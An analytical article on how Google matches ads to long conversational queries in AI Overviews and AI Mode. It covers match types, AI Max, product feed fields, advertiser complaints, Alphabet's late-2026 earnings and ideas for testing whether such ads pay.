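| Wording of the ad | Google writes a line about dumbbells that fit under a bed | Documented for the newest AI Mode formats, which generate text for each query |

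Google hasn't said that it matches ads to the short searches in the first step, though "compact home gym equipment" looks just like a keyword. Marvin and Monkman both mentioned only the query and the response. The short searches could still affect the ad indirectly, because they determine what material goes into the answer.

The idea that the model's searches are short comes partly from research on other companies' products. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, but almost all the assistants' web queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Those queries were still longer than typical human searches, which have two to four terms.

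The study did not include Google, whose results may differ. The assistants it tested averaged between 1.8 web queries per prompt (Claude) and 4.55 (Grok), whereas Fox has said AI Mode can run up to thousands of searches for one request. The study's prompts were also much longer than the 7.22-word average Semrush found in AI Mode, so Google's model may have less to condense.

In the assistants' first round of searches, about 30% of the terms could be traced to the latest prompt and 80% to the conversation history, with some overlap. This is especially relevant to follow-up queries, which Google now has to match with ads as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that on 28 October the company announced ads on follow-ups in the United States.

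### What Google asks advertisers to use

Google advises advertisers to let its AI make more of the matching decisions. The simplest way is to combine broad match with Smart Bidding, which adjusts each bid based on the result Google predicts.

AI Max applies broad match behaviour to an advertiser's exact and phrase match keywords. It also adds keywordless matching, which finds searches that fit the advertiser's web pages. It can write ad text and choose which page a click leads to. Performance Max is a separate type of campaign that runs across Google's services, including Search and YouTube. The advertiser supplies goals, text and images, and Google decides where the ads appear.

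Google began moving campaigns that used two older automated settings to AI Max by default on 1 September 2026. PPC Land reports a February 2027 deadline for Dynamic Search Ads, an older format that doesn't use keywords.

Many advertisers thought they needed AI Max to appear in AI search at all. In Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*, Marvin said that broad match was enough. Exact and phrase match were still excluded then, but Google tested them in AI Mode in September and updated its help page on 28 October to allow them in both AI products for direct requests. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, confirmed with Google that the change was live. As of early December 2026, the position for text ads is:

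| Setting | Direct request, such as "pool vacuum cleaners" | Exploratory question, such as why a pool is green | Newest AI Mode formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact or phrase match alone | Eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Broad match | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| AI Max or Performance Max | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible if Google may customise the text |

Google hasn't published a test for telling a direct request from an exploratory question. The dumbbell maker has to guess whether the question about a small flat and a bad wrist is direct because it names the product, or exploratory because it asks for advice.

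### Six product data fields for retailers

Google matches Shopping ads, which show retailers' products, using product data that the retailer uploads to Merchant Center rather than keywords, so longer queries make the quality of that data more important. On the podcast, Marvin advised retailers to look at six optional fields. They correspond to the six "conversational attributes" listed in Productsup's *Google introduces 6 conversational attributes in Merchant Center*.

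| Field | What it supplies | Example for a dumbbell maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | Common questions about the product, with the retailer's answers | "Can I change the weight with one hand?" "Yes, by turning the dial." |
| Document link | A link to a PDF, such as a manual | Assembly and safety instructions |
| Related product | Links to accessories, required parts or substitutes | A stand that fits the dumbbells |
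| Item group title | A shared name for a product sold in several versions | "Compact adjustable dumbbell" |
| Variant option | What distinguishes one version from another | 10 kg or 20 kg |
| Popularity rank | A score from 0 to 100 for how well the product sells | 95.5 for a bestseller |

The question-and-answer field is the best suited to long queries. Mergado's *Conversational Attributes in Google Shopping Feeds* says a retailer can submit up to 30 pairs per product, with 1,000 characters for each question and each answer, which leaves plenty of room to address conditions like a bad wrist. The popularity score is less informative than it sounds, because Google's *Popularity rank [popularity_rank]* defines it relative to the retailer's own range, so a bestseller can score 95 even in a shop that is failing.

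Leaving the fields empty doesn't affect whether Google approves a product. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's ads and commerce business, said in May that such detail "goes a long way" in answering conversational queries, but Google hasn't published data on its effect on ads. Retailers with thorough descriptions may gain little from using the fields. Mergado's *AI Mode attributes in Google Shopping feed (conversational attributes)* says they needn't repeat information they already provide elsewhere.

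### Do longer queries require automated matching?

Google executive Dan Taylor told Digiday that keyword-based planning "just is not a durable way" to approach conversational search. Monkman, another Google executive, called it "very difficult to ever choose keywords manually that can match these queries."

There is a good case for this. Nobody can list millions of wordings, and a photograph may contain no words to match. A person may also need a product without knowing it exists, and the answer can reveal that need, as in the green-pool example. Long questions also include details that a two-word keyword leaves out, such as "small flat" and "bad wrist", which help Google identify a suitable dumbbell.

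Google also says that AI Max brings 27% more conversions than campaigns that mostly use exact and phrase match, at a similar cost. But that figure doesn't separate long queries from short ones, and much of the gain could come from short searches that the advertiser forgot to list. In a Smarter Ecommerce study of more than 250 retail campaigns, AI Max earned about 35% less per dollar of advertising than the traditional match types. Neither comparison tests whether long questions in particular need automation.

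Treating length as the obstacle weakens Google's argument. Phrase match could handle the 12-word query "Which pool vacuum cleaner copes best with leaves and costs under $200?" because it names the product. But a shop selling vacuum cleaners would still need Google to infer its connection to the two-word query "green pool". Google's October rule accounts for this by sorting queries according to how directly they express a wish to buy.

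That rule also shows that Google chose some of the limits on keywords. In the green-pool example, Google's AI works out that ads for "pool vacuum cleaners" would fit. A shop with those words on broad match can then appear, but a shop with the same words on exact match can't, because Google excludes exact and phrase match from "contextual matching on broader exploratory questions". Google could make the second shop eligible too by letting advertisers apply exact match to the need its AI has identified.

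Google could reply that an advertiser who chooses exact match has asked for people searching for a pool vacuum, and that someone with a green pool may only need chlorine. This is a reasonable defence of the default, but an optional setting would address that concern. Long questions often need AI to interpret them, but that doesn't mean advertisers have to give up choosing which interpretations they will pay for.

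### Advertisers' objections and Google's replies

The most basic complaint is that advertisers can't opt out of ads in AI Overviews or AI Mode without also giving up their ordinary search ads. Until the autumn, advertisers could in practice stay out of AI search by using only exact and phrase match, but now that only keeps their ads off exploratory questions. Google also doesn't report results from these placements separately, so advertisers can't easily tell whether they would want to opt out.

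Google's main response is AI Brief, which lets advertisers give AI Max instructions in ordinary language. Google's *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance* lists sample instructions, including "never mention prices" and "prioritize searches for healthy pantry staples". Advertisers can see sample ads and searches before they commit. This could suit long questions better than a keyword list, since a dumbbell maker could ask Google to avoid people who want exercises without equipment, however they phrase their searches. But Google's AI has to interpret both the instruction and the search, and Google hasn't published how often it interprets them correctly.

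Microsoft gives advertisers a firmer guarantee. It confirmed in December 2025 that exact match keywords have absolute priority over its other campaign types when they compete for the same placement, and it released its own AI Max the following August. A search company can evidently offer automated matching without weakening that priority, though the guarantee doesn't help advertisers whose keywords don't match a long question.

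Excluding searches is a harder problem. Michael Hulsmann, founder of the firm SearchSavior, argues that Google has loosened its matching while negative keywords still follow strict rules from a decade ago. A dumbbell maker that blocks "free" won't necessarily block "I don't want to spend anything", and Google's approximations in the search terms report make such misses harder to spot. Google raised the limit on negative keywords in Performance Max from 100 to 10,000 in March 2025, but a longer list doesn't help much when there are millions of possible wordings.

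Google acknowledges in its developer documentation that matching can go too far. For example, a water-filter seller's ads might appear on searches for pool cleaning services. Google tells advertisers to block such searches with negative keywords, and to exclude brands or web pages when those are the problem. Strict negative keywords have the advantage of being predictable. If Google interpreted them as loosely as broad match keywords, blocking "free" might also block people looking for free delivery.

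Companies that sell regulated products worry about the wording of the ad as well as the search. A lender may have to include a particular warning, which is difficult if Google writes the text and chooses the landing page. Google used to guarantee mandatory text only if the advertiser controlled the landing page. It has since announced text disclaimers, which it says will always appear, even when its AI chooses the page.

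A disclaimer doesn't make the rest of the ad compliant. In one of the new AI Mode formats, Google's AI writes an explanation of the advertiser's product from search results, and the advertiser can't directly influence it. Monkman says this independence improves users' trust. For a regulated company, it also means a description it hasn't approved can appear beside its ad.

Google avoids part of the problem by not showing ads in AI Overviews for some categories. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* lists finance, healthcare, alcohol and gambling among them. Long questions make these categories difficult to apply, because people mention personal details that they would leave out of a short search. "Workout without cardio" is about fitness, but adding "with a bad wrist" might make it a healthcare question and rule out the dumbbell maker's ad.

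## What longer queries are worth to advertisers and to Google

The commercial argument for long queries is that Google learns more about what a person wants from a longer query, can use that detail to choose a better-matched ad, and the better match earns more. Any of these steps can fail, and a better match can affect the dumbbell maker's earnings and Google's differently.

### From a longer query to a more valuable ad

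A longer query doesn't always contain more information. "Which adjustable dumbbells suit a small flat and a bad wrist?" rules out many products that "adjustable dumbbells" would cover. But Google's 13-word sample question about hating cardio contains hardly any information that "workout without cardio" doesn't.

Detail in a query improves the match only if it separates one product from another. A dumbbell maker that sells a compact model and a padded grip can use "small flat" and "bad wrist", but those details are of little use to a maker with one standard model. Detail can also rule an ad out. If someone adds "with no equipment", Google should drop the dumbbell ad, so the maker avoids paying for a wasted click and Google loses the revenue from it.

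For an advertiser, a click is worth the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit on that sale. Suppose a dumbbell maker earns a $40 profit on each sale, before advertising costs. If one click in 200 from a long fitness question leads to a sale, each click is worth 20 cents. A better-matched ad that doubles the chance of a sale raises that to 40 cents. A click from someone who searches for "buy adjustable dumbbells" might lead to a sale one time in 20, which makes it worth $2, five times as much as a click from the long question even with the better ad.

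How much a query says is therefore a separate matter from how close its author is to buying:

| | Says little | Says a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to buying | "buy adjustable dumbbells" | "Where can I get 20 kg adjustable dumbbells delivered tomorrow for under $150?" |
| Far from buying | "workout without cardio" | "I hate cardio and have a bad wrist. How could I start getting fit at home?" |

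Google doesn't necessarily earn more from a better match, because the price of a click depends partly on competing bids. If ten makers compete for "adjustable dumbbells" but only two sell anything suitable for a bad wrist, the winning bidder on a search that mentions the wrist gets a more promising customer and faces less competition.

### Google's case

On Alphabet's February 2026 earnings call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said Gemini's ability to interpret intent had helped Google show ads on longer, more complex searches that were "previously challenging to monetize". Google had launched improvements to how its models interpret queries almost every month for two years, and he said this work had also reduced the number of irrelevant ads.

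Schindler gave no figure for how many long searches now carry ads or what those ads earn. Search revenue grew 17% that quarter, but he attributed the growth to strength across all major industries, so it can't be credited to long queries. He also gave examples of advertisers that had succeeded with AI Max, including the fashion retailer Aritzia, which reported an 80% increase in conversion value. Google chose these examples, and they don't separate long queries from short ones.

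Ads on long searches can pay off for Google even if they are cheap. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Ross Sandler of Barclays said that about 20% of Google's queries had historically been commercial. Suppose 20 of every 100 queries earn 25 cents each and the rest earn nothing. If ten of the other 80 start earning 5 cents each, Google's revenue rises 10%, from $5 to $5.50. Schindler saw this kind of opportunity in queries that aren't fully commercial but have some connection to a purchase.

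On the same call, Schindler said AI Overviews earned money "at approximately the same rate", counting ads above, below and within the summary. He didn't say what he was comparing them with, but he presumably meant ordinary search. Adthena found ads within the summary on only 0.052% of the searches it monitored the following month, so nearly all the money must have come from the ads above and below it, which Google chooses with its existing system. Schindler's statement is decent evidence that a summary needn't reduce advertising revenue, but not much evidence of whether Google can earn more from a long question by analyzing it closely.

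Analyst Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked how the longer queries in AI Mode affected return on ad spend, the sales an advertiser gets for each dollar of advertising. Schindler replied that Google was still testing ads in AI Mode and that it was "too early to tell".

### The results on the day of the podcast

A year later, AI Mode's earnings emerged as a problem. Alphabet announced its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, the day Google published the podcast. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Search and other revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion, about $1.5 billion less than analysts expected. Pichai had reported growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) notes that growth had slowed for two quarters in a row, even though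 queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

An analyst asked why faster query growth wasn't producing faster revenue growth. Schindler gave several reasons, in this order of importance as Ehsan reports them:

- Exchange rates were "the single largest driver" of the slowdown relative to the second quarter.
- Asia-Pacific retailers had suffered when the European Union ended its de minimis exemption, which had let low-value parcels in without customs duty. Media and entertainment companies were also spending less after a second quarter lifted by the World Cup.
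- AI Mode queries had grown strongly, which had an effect because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode".

Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that Search faced a harder comparison because its growth had picked up in late 2025. Ehsan quotes Ashkenazi as saying "We left about 3 points of growth versus Q3", but the word was probably "lapped", which investors use when comparing growth with a strong earlier period.

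Growth slowed by five percentage points between the second and third quarters. If the comparison took three points and currency took more than that, the two together exceed the whole slowdown, even before counting AI Mode. Schindler may have left the comparison out of his ranking, or faster growth elsewhere may have offset part of these effects. Nobody outside Google can work out AI Mode's part, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) notes that the company didn't reveal how much less AI Mode earns.

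Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, makes its own division of the reasons Google gave, arguing that all are temporary except one, apparently AI Mode. Schindler said AI Mode's earnings would improve over time, while Ashkenazi expected the harder comparison to continue into the fourth quarter. The World Cup boost was a one-off, and exchange rates can move either way. The European change will stop holding down annual growth after a year, even if the lost advertising never returns. AI Mode is harder to classify because it will keep holding down revenue if its use grows faster than Google can raise what each query earns.

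*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4%, which together increased spending on clicks by about 12%. Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and the cost per click again rose 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown by roughly 12.5% in the first half, so the slowdown since then came from slower growth in clicks, not in prices.

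That is a little surprising if currency was the main cause, because exchange rates change the dollar value of a click, not the number of clicks. Prices in local currencies may have risen enough to hide the effect, or the second quarter may have differed from the half-year as a whole. The figures also include clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and don't separate out AI Mode.

*Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. The fall can't be attributed to AI Mode alone, because profit per share also missed expectations and the company was spending more cash than its business brought in.

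### New queries and replaced ones

AI Mode can earn less per query than traditional search and still increase Google's total revenue. Schindler said on the October call that the majority of AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made those searches. If 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries were new and the other 40 replaced traditional searches that earned 10 cents each, Google would lose $4 and would need to earn an average of 4 cents per AI Mode query to recover it.

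More generally, if a share n of AI Mode queries is new, and each AI Mode query earns m times as much as the searches it replaces, Google gains when:

m > 1 − n

If 60% of AI Mode queries are new, AI Mode has to earn at least 40% as much per query as traditional search. "Majority" could mean anything from 51% to 90%, which would put that threshold anywhere from 49% down to 10%. Investors can't tell whether AI Mode meets the threshold without knowing both the share of queries that are new and how much AI Mode earns per query relative to traditional search.

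Schindler's two remarks are also in tension. New queries that carry any ads add to revenue, so they can't reduce its growth, even if revenue then grows more slowly than the number of queries. If AI Mode did slow Search's revenue growth, some of its queries probably replaced searches that earned more. But Schindler may only have meant that AI Mode contributed to the gap between query growth and revenue growth, which the analyst had asked about.

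The effect on Google's revenue could be small. If 60% of AI Mode queries were new and all AI Mode queries earned a fifth as much as traditional ones, AI Mode would reduce Search revenue by about 1.4% at Similarweb's estimate of a 6.8% share. This assumes that the searches it replaced had earned an average amount. If most of them never carried ads, Google lost little or no revenue.

Earnings per query are an awkward way to compare AI Mode with traditional search, because people may use a different number of queries for the same task. In Semrush's 2025 data, traditional sessions had about twice as many queries as AI Mode sessions. If both kinds of session served the same need, an AI Mode query would have to earn about twice as much as a traditional one to keep revenue per session level. Long follow-up conversations have the opposite effect, since ten queries that each earn little could together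 earn more than a single search that earns a lot.

### Where Adthena found ads

Adthena's data give some idea of which searches had AI ads in the first place. Its report of April 2026, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail, draws on 29.1 million queries from November 2025 to March 2026. AI ad placements appeared on 0.12% of the tracked queries in the United States, or about one in 830. More than 60% of all appearances in AI Overviews were on searches of three or four words. These are some of the counts from March:

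| Words in the query | Ad appearances in AI Overviews |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 7,367 |
| 3 | 16,381 |
| 4 | 12,404 |
| 7 | 1,047 |
| 9 or 10 | Double digits |

Adthena concluded that the "conversational era" hadn't yet reached the ad auction, which is a reasonable summary of the total number of ads. But the counts don't show whether Google is more likely to show ads on short queries, because they also depend on how many queries of each length Adthena tracked. For example, ads on 1% of 100,000 three-word queries would count as 1,000 appearances, while ads on 10% of 500 nine-word queries would count as only 50, even though the long queries were ten times as likely to carry an ad.

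According to Adthena figures reported by PPC Land, ad visibility reached 84% for retailers on queries of nine words or more, 79% for financial services on queries of similar length, and 87.5% for travel on nine-word queries. But in healthcare, ad visibility above the AI Overview dropped to 0% once queries exceeded ten words.

PPC Land presents these percentages as the share of searches that show AI Overview ads, but that is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 0.12%. They probably cover a much narrower group, perhaps searches where Adthena had already found ads. PPC Land also gives 84% and 79% as the figures for retail and finance searches of any length, so it's unclear whether visibility rises with length in those industries. The travel figure equals seven out of eight, and because the data includes so few long queries, the sample may have been nearly that small.

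Adthena sells tools for monitoring search ads, so it gains if advertisers believe that AI placements are important and hard to follow. That incentive doesn't explain why it found so few. A bigger limitation is that the counts cover AI Overviews but not AI Mode, where Google reports the longest queries. Placement patterns also change quickly, as Adthena's September data showed.

Adthena's case study of the internet provider Cox Communications shows how Google and an advertiser can fare differently on the same search. AI Overviews appeared on 84% to 94% of searches for "Cox Internet Plans". The share of people who clicked Cox's ad fell from 68% to 45%, while the cost per click rose from $2.45 to $4.82. For every 100 times the ad appeared, Google's income rose from about $167 to $217, while Cox got 23 fewer clicks.

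The lower price dates from 2023, so AI Overviews may not have caused the whole change. The example is also a three-word search for a brand. Still, it shows that steady or rising earnings on pages with AI Overviews can come from advertisers paying more to stay visible, not just from better-matched ads.

### Why AI Mode earns less

Schindler attributes the AI Mode gap partly to many of its queries being "upper funnel". Marketers picture buying as a funnel, with many people browsing at the wide top and a few paying at the narrow bottom. An upper-funnel query comes early, when someone is still working out what they need. TechSpot quotes Schindler as saying that these queries let Google capture "new, high-value commercial intent". That description is optimistic, because people at this stage may be weeks from buying anything.

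Some evidence supports the idea. Queries about planning have grown faster than AI Mode as a whole, and Google treats exploratory questions as a separate category when it matches ads. But long questions can also come late in a purchase. Someone who asks which adjustable dumbbells suit a bad wrist has already settled on dumbbells. Iannelli and Ai found that people more often searched before turning to an AI assistant than afterwards, though their study left out AI Mode. If the same is true of AI Mode, many of its queries come in the middle of a purchase.

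The gap also has explanations that have nothing to do with how close people are to buying, and they would leave different traces in Google's records:

| Why AI Mode might earn less | What Google's records would show |
| --- | --- |
| Google shows few ads there | Few ads per query, but normal clicks, prices and sales for each ad |
| The answer gives people all they need | A normal number of ads, but few clicks |
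| People are far from buying | Normal clicks, but few sales soon afterwards and low prices |

A shortage of ads must account for part of it. In February 2026 Schindler said Google was in the early stages of experimenting with ads in AI Mode. Google expanded the ads to ten more countries only in the week of the October results, after the quarter had ended. Ehsan also suggests that AI Mode's long answers may leave less space for ads.

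If the main cause is a shortage of ads, Google can close much of the gap by showing more of them, provided it can find room. If the main cause is that people are far from buying, more ads will mostly bring advertisers clicks that are worth little in the short term. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) advises advertisers to protect their budgets and test whether this kind of discovery pays.

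### A controlled test of the ads

Ordinary conversion reports can't show whether early ads pay. Suppose someone sees the dumbbell maker's ad in AI Mode, searches for the brand a week later and buys. A report that credits only the last click makes the AI Mode ad look worthless, while one that credits every ad the person clicked may count a sale that would have happened anyway.

A controlled test would randomly divide people, not queries, into two groups. Google would show the maker's ads in AI Mode to only one group and leave its other ads unchanged for both. The maker would then compare everything each group bought from it over several weeks, through any route, including shops, to calculate the extra profit after advertising costs. Google would compare its total advertising revenue per person in each group, since an ad in AI Mode might replace a click Google would have sold later.

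Such a test needs a lot of people. Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 people buy without the ads and 520 buy with them. At $40 a sale, the 20 extra sales bring in $800, so the ads pay for themselves if they cost less than that. But chance alone would often produce a difference of 30 sales between groups of that size. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 2 million people in each group. Google could easily run a test that large, but most advertisers couldn't. Advertisers could switch AI Max on in some regions and off in others, but that would test all of AI Max's matching, not AI Mode alone.

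This would show whether ads in AI Mode are profitable, but not whether query length affects that profit. To test that, Google could randomly split a set of long questions in half, choosing ads for one half using the full text and for the other using a three-word summary, such as "adjustable dumbbell set". The people and their needs would be alike in both halves, so any difference in profit would be the value of the extra words.
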